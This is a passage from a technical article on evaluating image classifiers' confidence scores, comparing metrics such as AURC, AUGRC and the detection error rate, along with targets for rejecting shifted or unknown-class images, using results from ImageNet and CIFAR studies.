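$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

where acc is plain accuracy. In the six-image example, the four correctly labelled and two mislabelled images form eight pairs. The correctly labelled image has the higher score in six of them, so AUROC_f is 0.75. Accuracy is 2/3, which gives

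$$\text{AUGRC} = 0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.056 + 0.056 = 0.11$$

If the ranking were perfect, only the second term would remain, so half of this classifier's AUGRC comes from poor ranking. With random scores, AUGRC would be half the error rate, or 0.17. Of the two training methods described earlier, the one with 90% accuracy has an AUGRC of 0.019 and the one with 80% has an AUGRC of 0.036, so the more accurate method has the better (lower) value.

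AUGRC is also half the probability that, for two images drawn at random, the more confident answer is wrong. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the whole probability, but their formula gives half.) In AUGRC, an error's weight is $G$, so an error more confident than 99% of the images counts about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. In AURC, it counts almost seven times as much.

They set out five requirements for a metric that averages over thresholds:

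- **Task alignment:** it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the confidence score ranks its answers.
- **Monotonicity:** if one of these improves and the other stays the same, the metric improves.
- **Ranking interpretability:** it measures ranking quality by how far the order is from the best one, as AUROC does.
- **Score flexibility:** it works with any confidence score, including one from a separate detector.
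- **Error flexibility:** it can use other measures of error than a wrong label, for example when some classes are rare.

AUROC_f fails the first requirement because it ignores accuracy. The Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers, fails the fourth because it needs probabilities from the classifier. According to Traub and colleagues, AURC fails the second and third, and only AUGRC meets all five.

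However, the second and third requirements largely decide the comparison in AUGRC's favor from the start, because they use AUROC_f as the measure of ranking quality and AUGRC is computed from AUROC_f and accuracy. In the earlier table, A and C have the same accuracy and AUROC_f, so they have the same AUGRC. Someone who thinks a mistake at rank 1 is especially bad could reasonably reject the third requirement and prefer C, which has the better AURC.

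### FD-Shifts with the new metric

Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on FD-Shifts. The table gives some of their AUGRC results, multiplied by 1,000. The dropout version of MSP averages the class probabilities over several runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet and the method of DeVries and Taylor both train a network to estimate its own confidence.

| Score | Wildlife, clean | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10, SVHN unknown |
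|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.0 | 54.6 | 187 | 291 |
| MSP with dropout | 42.8 | 53.1 | 176 | 294 |
| Maximum logit | 60.3 | 65.6 | 200 | 288 |
| ConfidNet | 82.0 | 57.5 | 192 | 291 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 61.7 | 69.6 | 214 | 287 |

No score consistently beat MSP, so the main finding of 2023 still held under the new metric, although dropout improved MSP in most settings. Of these five methods, DeVries and Taylor's is the worst on corrupted images and the best, by a small margin, on unknown ones.

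AUGRC values in different columns can't be compared as measures of ranking quality, because every unknown image counts as an error, so adding unknown images raises AUGRC even if the ranking is perfect. If half of the test images are unknown, accuracy cannot exceed 50%, and AUGRC cannot fall below 0.125 (125 on the table's scale).

MSP also does well in a more recent paper, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which tests how well different scores predict an ImageNet classifier's errors. The table shows some of the paper's results for noisy images and for ImageNet-R.

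| Score | Noise, e-AURC | Noise, AUROC_f | ImageNet-R, e-AURC | ImageNet-R, AUROC_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 0.857 | 109.3 | 0.837 |
| GEN | 75.3 | 0.816 | 106.6 | 0.838 |
| Maximum logit | 85.3 | 0.810 | 129.8 | 0.821 |
| ReAct | 88.5 | 0.790 | 117.3 | 0.820 |
| ASH | 104.9 | 0.760 | 157.4 | 0.780 |
| Energy | 110.0 | 0.758 | 143.6 | 0.801 |

ASH and ReAct detected unknown classes better than MSP in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, but they are much worse than MSP at finding errors on noisy images. The ranking of some scores also depends on the metric. On ImageNet-R, ReAct is clearly better than the maximum logit by e-AURC, but the two are almost equal by AUROC_f, with the maximum logit slightly ahead.

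### Does AUGRC change the rankings?

Traub and colleagues ranked the 13 scores by AURC and by AUGRC on the clean test images of all six datasets. They repeated each comparison on 500 random resamples of the test set to check that the differences did not depend on a few images. The three best scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets.

The main example compares two confidence scores on CIFAR-10. The first comes from DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier with an extra output for declining to answer and uses that output as the score. The second is the entropy of the class probabilities, averaged over dropout runs. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC_f, but it ranked eighth under AURC, while the entropy score ranked fifth. Under AUGRC, DeepGamblers ranked third and the entropy score seventh, although their values were close, at 0.0044 for DeepGamblers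 and 0.0047 for the entropy score.

DeepGamblers made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones pushed up its AURC. The researchers found that those images were either mislabeled or ambiguous. AURC can therefore heavily penalize a classifier for a confident answer that is right. This is a practical reason to use AUGRC on datasets such as ImageNet, where Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the validation labels were incorrect.

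Some of the other changes in rank arose because, in the main comparison, the researchers used each metric to choose the methods' settings as well as to rank them. For example, on the groups of ImageNet classes, an entropy score from a DeepGamblers network ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC. When both rankings used the settings chosen with AUGRC, it ranked first under AURC and still second under AUGRC. This does not affect the CIFAR-10 example, where the ranks stayed the same with shared settings.

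### Replies to AUGRC

The most direct defence of AURC comes from malware research. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) considered AUGRC but kept e-AURC as their main metric because it gives more weight to risk at low coverage. They worry about errors made with such high confidence that no reasonable threshold would send them to an analyst. The two metrics ranked the methods they tested similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91.

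Their own deployment test makes the choice less obvious. The target is to send an average of 11.7% of apps to analysts, so the system normally operates at high coverage. Its performance when it accepts only the top tenth of apps therefore has little direct bearing on its use. Confident errors matter at high coverage, but AUGRC counts them too. Herzog and colleagues also measure performance at the planned workload, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

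Subtracting the best possible AURC does not remove the effect of accuracy, so evaluators read e-AURC together with a measure of classification performance. With random confidence scores, e-AURC is about 0.095 for a classifier with a 10% error rate and 0.179 for one with a 20% error rate, even though both rankings are equally useless. *Better than Average* (2026), a study of image segmentation, nevertheless uses e-AURC on the grounds that it makes the model's absolute performance irrelevant.

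Another difficulty is that AUGRC often adds nothing to AUROC_f. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on diagnosing rare diseases, points out that two confidence scores for the same classifier share the same accuracy. With accuracy fixed, AUGRC is a linear function of AUROC_f, so both metrics rank the scores in the same order and neither can independently check the other. AUGRC is more informative when the classifiers differ, as they do when a confidence score requires its own training method.

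AUGRC and AURC are not equivalent, even when the error rate is fixed. Systems A and C above are both wrong on 20% of images and have an AUGRC of 0.060, but their AURCs are 0.195 and 0.077. *SpatialUQ* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, uses AURC on the grounds that the two are equivalent in its test, where the failure rate is fixed at 25%.

Neither metric normally distinguishes a harmless mistake from a serious one. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC while one makes more serious errors, and that any metric based only on the sequence of right and wrong answers has this limitation. A dermatologist would care whether a classifier's confident errors are missed melanomas or false alarms. Evaluators can weight errors differently, as the fifth requirement allows, but they have to choose the weights first.

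### Which metric researchers use now

Zhou and colleagues (2025) still call AURC the foremost metric for selective classification. It is also common in recent work on images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses it alongside AUROC_f, and *ShiftGuard* (2026) adds the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

Other work has also adopted AUGRC, sometimes alongside AURC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both, and *FailCatcher*, a software toolkit for detecting classifiers' failures, computes both along with AUROC_f. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC to choose between models. It warns that the way software calculates the area can change which model ranks first. For the six known images, joining the points of the curve with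 straight lines gives 0.11, while averaging the six generalised risks gives 0.14. The difference equals the error rate divided by twice the number of images, so it is tiny in a large test but can change the result of a close comparison between classifiers with different accuracies. The treatment of tied scores can matter too, and the paper averages over all possible orders within a tie.

For a system with a fixed threshold, Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk at that threshold. (The detection accuracy rate, DAR, is another single-threshold measure.) If the user can rule out only some coverage levels, they suggest computing AUGRC over the rest.

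## Should an image be rejected for being unfamiliar or for being misclassified?

A system gets a good AUROC by giving low scores to unknown classes, and a good AURC by giving low scores to its own wrong answers. A low score serves both aims when an image belongs to an unknown class, because any label the classifier gives it is wrong. The aims can conflict when a blurred photograph of a dog looks unfamiliar, since the classifier may still label it correctly.

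### Three targets for a shifted image

Researchers have set three targets for shifted images of known classes. According to Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, Generalized ODIN (2020) was the first work on OOD detection to consider such images, and it counted all of them as images to reject. Full-spectrum detection instead aims to accept them all. Averly and Chao proposed a third target, which they call model-specific, in which the system should accept the shifted images that its classifier labels correctly and reject the rest.

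| Image | Reject all shifted images | Full-spectrum | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, label right | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clean, label wrong | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Shifted, label right | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Shifted, label wrong | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Unknown class | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A system's score can change greatly depending on which images it is supposed to reject. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 shifted images correctly, and the system accepts 55 of those 60 and 15 of the other 40. It made 30 correct decisions if it should have rejected every shifted image, and 70 if it should have accepted them all. Under the model-specific target, it should have accepted only the images the classifier labeled correctly, so 80 decisions were correct, consisting of 55 acceptances and 25 rejections.

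### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that rejecting shifted images contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. In one of their three benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected in the Valencia region of Spain. The system should accept chest X-rays from other sources, including a hospital in Hannover, but reject X-rays of hands and other bones.

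In another benchmark, the known classes are handwritten digits, and the shifted images include photographs of house numbers. The energy score failed to separate known from unknown images there. Yang and colleagues' remedy was to remove the influence of style from the score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Here $p(x)$ measures how common the image's high-level features are in the training data, and $p(x_n)$ measures how common its style is, using simple statistics of the network's first layer. A digit in an unusual style has a low value for both, so the subtraction can cancel the style's effect. The formula assumes that content and style vary independently, which is rarely exactly true of photographs.

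The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 adds three kinds of shifted image to the known ImageNet images: 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNetV2. Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9 to 66.2. The best result, 69.7, combined AugMix training with SHE, a score that uses stored features of the training images.

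Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons for accepting shifted images. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an oddly lit dog something new, and rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to generalise. The second reason applies only when the classifier labels the image correctly. In their full-spectrum test, the standard ResNet-50 labelled 54.4% of the known images correctly, so a detector with a perfect score would accept all the known images even though nearly half would be mislabelled.

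### Rejecting only what this classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao tested ImageNet classifiers on four shifted sets and eight unknown-class sets. They first checked whether either of the simpler targets was reasonable. The table shows how many shifted images two networks labelled correctly, and how many a system would accept if it scored images by MSP and set its threshold to accept 95% of clean images. ImageNet-A's makers chose its photographs because a classifier had confidently mislabelled them.

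| Shifted set | ResNet-50, label right | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP ViT-L/14, label right | CLIP ViT-L/14, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 75.8% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 59.6% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 91.2% |

The larger CLIP network correctly labels 88% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, and rejecting every rendition would throw those labels away. Accepting every sketch would give a ResNet-50 user wrong labels for three-quarters of them. In the ImageNet-A row, ResNet-50 mislabels every image, so the full-spectrum target requires accepting them all and the model-specific target requires rejecting them all. The ResNet-50 system accepts 81.5% of these images, so its decisions are 81.5% correct under the first target and 18.5% correct under the second.

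For the main experiments, Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly, instead of 95% of all clean images. Images that the classifier gets wrong tend to have low scores, so leaving them out allows a higher threshold. In the ten-image example, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and two unknown images pass instead of three. This improved rejection of unknown classes for all five scores they tested. The improvement was largest for MSP, which then matched newer scores.

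MSP was also the best score for separating correct from incorrect predictions on clean images, and generally the best on shifted ones. No score was consistently best at rejecting images from unknown classes, so Averly and Chao suggest combining MSP with another detector.

They also report that classifiers with higher accuracy on shifted images were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured this with an F-measure, which rises with accuracy even if the confidence score is useless. A system that accepts every sketch has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to its accuracy. Its F-measure would be 0.39 with ResNet-50 and 0.75 with CLIP ViT-L/14, although neither system separates right answers from wrong ones.

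### Does each classifier get a different test?

This problem is part of a wider objection to the model-specific target. The images a system should reject depend on the classifier, so two classifiers are tested differently even on the same images. Suppose classifier A mislabels 10 of 100 shifted images and classifier B mislabels 50. Each accepts all of its right answers and five of its wrong ones. A accepts 50% of its errors and B only 10%, so B looks like the better detector. But A's user gets 90 correct labels and B's user gets 50, with five undetected errors each. A may detect a smaller share of its errors simply because its few mistakes are on the hardest images.

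An evaluator can answer this objection by reporting classification accuracy beside the detection result, as Averly and Chao do, or by using a measure that divides by the total number of images. Such measures include the detection error rate (DER) and generalised risk, which is 5% for both systems here. The objection does not apply when an evaluator compares several confidence scores on one classifier, because the classifier's correct and incorrect labels are the same for every score.

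Averly and Chao add that the fixed targets rest on unstated assumptions about the classifier. Accepting every known-class image is right if the classifier labels all of them correctly, and rejecting every shifted image is right if it labels every clean image correctly and every shifted image incorrectly. No classifier in their table meets either condition.

A model-specific target loses some information because it counts a mislabelled dog and a raccoon as the same kind of failure. This suits someone who wants correct labels, but not a biologist who wants to find new species.

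### Uncertain, unusual or unknown?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues, from the biologist's point of view, that a classifier trained only on known classes need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Scores such as MSP measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the network's representation of an image is. Neither measures whether the image shows something new.

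In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. It was then shown dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A larger experiment asked how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the score. For networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to separate known from unknown images, using the true answers. No real detector has those answers, so they treat any remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, even a very large DINOv2 network pretrained on internet-scale data had an irreducible error of more than 5%. (A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so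 the limit is not strict.)

Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular unknown set, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC improved by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know which unknown objects will appear can't know which features to keep.

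A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so low confidence in any one class is reasonable. MSP and similar scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also often confident about unknown images. The paper's example is the "striped" class in Textures, where the scores did no better than chance. This example is less convincing because Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra, a known ImageNet object, in that class.

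Two common remedies, Outlier Exposure and an extra "unknown" class, work only when their training examples resemble the unknown images that arrive later. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most unknown sets for CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. A developer may therefore have to choose between recognising familiar objects in new conditions and rejecting new objects.

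Most of this criticism does not apply if the only goal is to catch mistakes on known classes. The classifier's uncertainty between labels is then close to the right thing to measure, and a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may be worth sending to a person even though it contains nothing new. But the criticism does apply if unknown objects can also appear. A dog that the network confidently calls a cat is an undetected error under every target.

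### The best rule needs two quantities

A system could reject images that are more typical of unknown images than of known ones, rather than images that are merely unusual. The two criteria can give different results even in one dimension. In an example from the 2025 paper, known data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 is rarer among the known data than a value of 2. But −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the known curve than under the unknown one, while 2 is about seven times more likely under the unknown curve. A rule that rejects rare values would therefore reject −3 before 2, even though 2 is more likely to come from the unknown data.

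The ratio of these two likelihoods appears in the theory of selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD). The aim of SCOD is to reject both mislabelled known images and unknown ones. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule. It depends on three costs that add up to 1:

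- $c_{\text{err}}$, for accepting a known image with a wrong label
- $c_{\text{out}}$, for accepting an unknown image
- $c_{\text{in}}$, for rejecting a known image

Let $p_{\max}$ be the true probability of the most likely known label, and let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be how likely image $x$ is among known and unknown images. Accepting $x$ has an expected cost of $c_{\text{err}}P_{\text{in}}(x)(1-p_{\max}) + c_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}(x)$. Rejecting it costs $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. The system should reject when accepting costs more. Dividing both sides by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule:

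$$c_{\text{err}}\,(1-p_{\max}) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term is the risk of a wrong label and the second is the risk that the image is unknown. With $c_{\text{err}} = c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$ and $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$, three invented images come out as follows:

| Image | $p_{\max}$ | $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ | Left-hand side | Decision |
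|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 | Accept |
| Raccoon that resembles a cat | 0.95 | 2 | 0.02 + 0.80 = 0.82 | Reject |
| Animal that could be a dog or a cat | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 | Reject |

No threshold on $p_{\max}$ alone can accept the first image and reject the second, and no threshold on the ratio alone can separate the first from the third.

Rejecting misclassified images and rejecting unfamiliar ones are the two extremes of this rule. If there is no penalty for accepting an unknown image, the second term is zero and the system should threshold the class probability. If there is no penalty for accepting a wrong label on a known image, the first term is zero and only the ratio matters. The penalties also have to reflect how common unknown images are, so the best rule for one setting may be wrong for another.

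MSP estimates $p_{\max}$ and can be badly misleading about unknown classes. Suppose the true probabilities for an image are 0.09 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.90 for raccoon. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs divides all the probability between those two classes, so the image's MSP is 0.09/0.10, or 0.90. Another image might have true probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0 for raccoon. Its MSP is 0.70, so the system would reject it before the first image, which is probably a raccoon. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no MSP threshold gives the same decisions as the best rule.

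### Combining two scores into one

In practice, nobody knows $P_{\text{out}}$, so developers have to replace the two quantities with estimates. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced SIRC, which multiplies them. As Narasimhan and colleagues write it, the system rejects an image when

$$(s_1 - a_1)\left(1 + e^{-(a_2 s_2 + a_3)}\right) < t$$

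where $s_1$ is a score for the label, such as MSP, and $s_2$ is a score for how familiar the image is. If $a_1$ is 1, the highest possible MSP, the first bracket is zero or negative. For a familiar image the second bracket is close to 1, so SIRC behaves like MSP. For an unfamiliar image it is larger, which pushes the product further below zero and makes rejection more likely.

Multiplying can fail because an MSP of exactly 1 makes the product zero, however unfamiliar the image is. The best rule adds the two risks, so either can be enough to reject the image. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore proposed a "plug-in" rule that estimates the two risks from existing scores and adds them.

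The test used ImageNet with equal numbers of known and unknown images. The measure was a version of AURC (lower is better) that counts accepting an unknown image three times as much as accepting a wrong label on a known one. The plug-in rule scored familiarity using either the overall size of an image's features or a residual score, which is based on the part of those features that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

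| Unknown images | MSP | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The plug-in rule was the best method on five of the eight unknown sets tested when it used the residual score, but it was worse than plain MSP on all eight when it used feature size. The theory gives the right way to combine two quantities, but using a poor estimate of one can give worse results than leaving it out.

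### Two thresholds instead of one

A system can also keep the scores separate. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting an image only if its familiarity score and its label score each reach their own threshold. The paper evaluates such systems with two "double scoring" (DS) metrics.

DS-F1 uses the simple open-set F-measure, in which recall is the CCR. The evaluator tries many pairs of thresholds and reports the highest value:

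$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2} \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the ten-image example, the best F-measure with one threshold is 0.62, reached when the threshold is 0.60. Suppose a second score is lower for images 3 and 6, which are unknown, than for all the others. A second threshold can then remove them. The system accepts five images and labels four of them correctly, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and the F-measure is 0.73.

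DS-AURC extends AURC in the same way. Coverage here is the share of known images that are accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted images that are unknown or misclassified. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk. In the example, when five of the six known images are accepted, the risk is 3/7 with one threshold and 1/5 with two.

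DS-F1 can't be lower than the best F-measure for either score alone, because the evaluator can always set the other threshold so low that it rejects nothing. DS-AURC can't be higher than AURC for the same reason. Li and colleagues prove both facts, but they also present the consistent improvement from double scoring as support for the new metrics. Since double scoring can't do worse on these metrics, only the size of the improvement is informative.

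Adding a second score to MSP helps only a little on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. MSP alone has an F-measure of 67.4 on the near sets and 57.0 on the far sets, and the best of more than a dozen second scores raises these to 67.7 and 59.2. A better training recipe, which Li and colleagues call SURE+, improves MSP alone by more, to 70.7 and 61.4. With a large DINOv3 network on ImageNet, adding ReAct as a second score raises the F-measure on the near sets from 75.4 to 76.8.

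One of their results contradicts the guarantee. The near DS-F1 is 67.5 with MSP as the label score and ViM as the familiarity score, but 47.3 with the roles swapped. An image must pass both thresholds in either case, so swapping the roles should not change the result, and the result should never fall below the 67.4 for MSP alone. The way the software searched for thresholds may be the cause, so the 47.3 is not good evidence that ViM is a poor label score.

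### Cross-entropy against CutMix

Li and colleagues argue for a joint metric mainly by comparing two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the other with CutMix. CutMix gave slightly higher accuracy (77.8% against 77.3%) and a better AUROC for rejecting handwritten digits from MNIST. But its AURC on known images was worse, so its confidence scores were less useful for predicting its mistakes. These separate metrics leave a developer unsure which network to choose, whereas the joint metrics, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, were both better for the cross-entropy network.

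That conclusion depends on the second score, which in the example was KLM. KLM compares an image's class probabilities with the typical pattern for each class. The table gives DS-F1 for KLM and two alternatives, averaged over three training runs, with MSP as the label score.

| Second score | Near, cross-entropy | Near, CutMix | Far, cross-entropy | Far, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | 67.4 | 66.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
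| OpenMax | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| KNN | 67.7 | 66.6 | 58.3 | 59.8 |

Cross-entropy does better than CutMix on the near sets with every score, but CutMix does better on the far sets with OpenMax or KNN. The ranking also reverses under DS-AURC. When each network uses its best second score, CutMix has the higher DS-F1 on the far sets, 60.8 against 59.2. We can use a joint metric to choose between two complete systems, but not to decide which training method is better in general.

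### Thresholds fixed in advance

DS-F1 uses the thresholds that work best on the test images, which a developer would not know. Li and colleagues therefore ran one test in which using two scores could have done worse than using one. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-100 validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown images, and then applied those thresholds to the CIFAR-100 test set mixed with MNIST.

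| Thresholds and test images | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and scored on validation images | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Chosen on validation images, scored on test images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Chosen and scored on test images | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using two scores still did better than using ReAct alone, but by only 1.1 points. Having to choose the thresholds in advance lowered the two-score system's result by 5.9 points. The chosen MSP threshold was 0.93, but 0.37 would have been best on the test. Finding a threshold that still works when the unknown images change would have helped this system far more than adding a second score did. The experiment covers only one pair of scores and one change of unknown images, so it is weak evidence about double scoring in general.

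### Why do near sets look easier on CIFAR-100?

On CIFAR-100, DS-F1 is about ten points higher on the near sets than on the far ones, although near classes should be harder to reject. Li and colleagues suggest this is because researchers have mostly designed detectors for far sets, but that would make the far results better.

A more likely explanation is the number of unknown images. The near sets are CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 images, and Tiny ImageNet, with about 7,500 after overlapping images were removed. Two of the far sets are much larger, with about 26,000 images in SVHN and 35,000 in Places365. The MNIST set must also have been large. With the standard 10,000 test digits, a system that accepted everything would have an F-measure of about 51, but the best in the table above is 31.9. A best score that low is possible only if the set had at least about 28,000 digits.

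As with AUPR, more unknown images lower the F-measure even if the detector works equally well. Suppose a system accepts 7,500 of 10,000 known images, labels 7,000 of those correctly, and accepts 25% of unknown images. Its F-measure is 0.72 with 8,000 unknown images and 0.53 with 35,000.

AUROC is unaffected by size, so it can help to separate the effect of size from that of difficulty. The next table compares AUROC with the ordinary F-measure for three single scores. The Gram score is based on correlations between a network's features.

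| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | F-measure, near | F-measure, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8 | 79.3 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| ViM | 73.4 | 79.1 | 59.9 | 55.1 |
| Gram | 54.4 | 70.7 | 53.2 | 46.1 |

Gram separates known images from the far sets much better than from the near sets, yet its F-measure is seven points lower on the far sets. ViM shows the same pattern. The far sets are slightly harder for MSP, but a 1.5-point difference in AUROC is unlikely to account for ten points of F-measure. The size of the sets probably explains most of the gap. An evaluator could remove this effect by using the same number of unknown images in each set, or by weighting the sets as if they were equal in size.

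## What does one accuracy figure across five kinds of test data show?

Under the model-specific target, a system should accept every image that its classifier labels correctly and reject all others. The target is the same for clean photographs, blurred ones and pictures of raccoons, so an evaluator can use the share of images that the system wrongly accepts or rejects as a single score for all of them.

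### The detection error rate

Zhu and colleagues call this share the detection error rate (DER). It takes three steps to compute:

1. Run the classifier on its training images and keep those it labels correctly.
2. Set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of these images (for DER95) or 99% (for DER99).
3. Apply this threshold to every test set, and count the accepted images with a wrong label and the rejected images with a right one.

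$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{accepted with a wrong label} + \text{rejected with a right label}}{\text{all images in the test set}}$$

On a set of unknown classes, every label is wrong, so DER is the share of images the system accepts. On a set of known classes, DER equals the ordinary error rate if the system never rejects an image. Rejecting images lowers DER only if the system rejects more wrong answers than right ones.

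The choice between the 95% and 99% thresholds can change DER a great deal. For a ResNet-50 using MSP as the score, the stricter 95% threshold lowered DER on Places, a set of scenes, from 45.1% to 24.0%. It raised DER on ImageNet's validation images from 18.8% to 20.4%, because the system rejected more correct answers. The increase can be much larger on shifted images. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, DER on corrupted photographs rose from 23.3% to 42.2%.

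Networks are usually more confident about images they were trained on than about new ones, so a threshold based on training images will probably reject more than 5% of the correctly labelled test images. But setting the threshold this way needs no unknown images, and it gives one threshold for all the test sets, as a deployed system would have.

### Nine scores on 45 classifiers

Zhu and colleagues applied DER to 45 ImageNet classifiers, from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, and compared nine confidence scores. Four of their eight test sets contain known classes: the validation images, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The other four are Textures, iNaturalist, Places and SUN, which is another set of scenes. The table gives the average DER99 over the eight sets for six of the classifiers.

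| Network | MSP | ReAct | ViM | KNN | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.6% | 34.8% | 46.7% | 69.2% | 48.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.8% | 73.7% | 49.0% |
| SENet154 | 28.7% | 25.1% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 68.1% |
| Swin-B | 25.9% | 28.5% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 59.9% |
| ViT-B16 | 24.9% | 22.6% | 23.9% | 24.3% | 23.1% |

MSP had the lowest average of all nine scores on the first three networks and was within five points of the best on the other three. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no score consistently beats MSP by a significant margin, and that the field may have overestimated its progress. However, on another network in their tables, the Mahalanobis score averaged 25.0% and MSP 33.8%, so a developer who has already chosen a network can sometimes get much better results with a score other than MSP.

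The newer scores can also fail badly on some networks. With ViM, the system accepted 98.9% of the iNaturalist images when the classifier was VGG19, but only 1.0% when it was Swin-B. A network's training can matter as much as its design. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another, improved KNN's result by 27 points on ResNet-50 but worsened it by 9 points on DeiT-B, a vision transformer. Zhu and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the choice of network as part of a detection method, rather than claim that the method works on any network.

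More accurate classifiers tended to have a lower DER. ViT-L16 was the best on both measures, and ResNet-18, the least accurate of the ResNets, did poorly on both. This is partly automatic, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on the four known-class sets leaves the system fewer to catch. There were exceptions. MSP and ViM had a lower DER on ResNet-101 than on a small vision transformer, even though the transformer was more accurate.

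Faults in the test sets also affect the average. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in about 60% of their sample from Places. Since DER treats every Places image as unknown, a perfect system would have a DER of about 60% on that set, well above the 45% for MSP on ResNet-50.

### From DER to DAR

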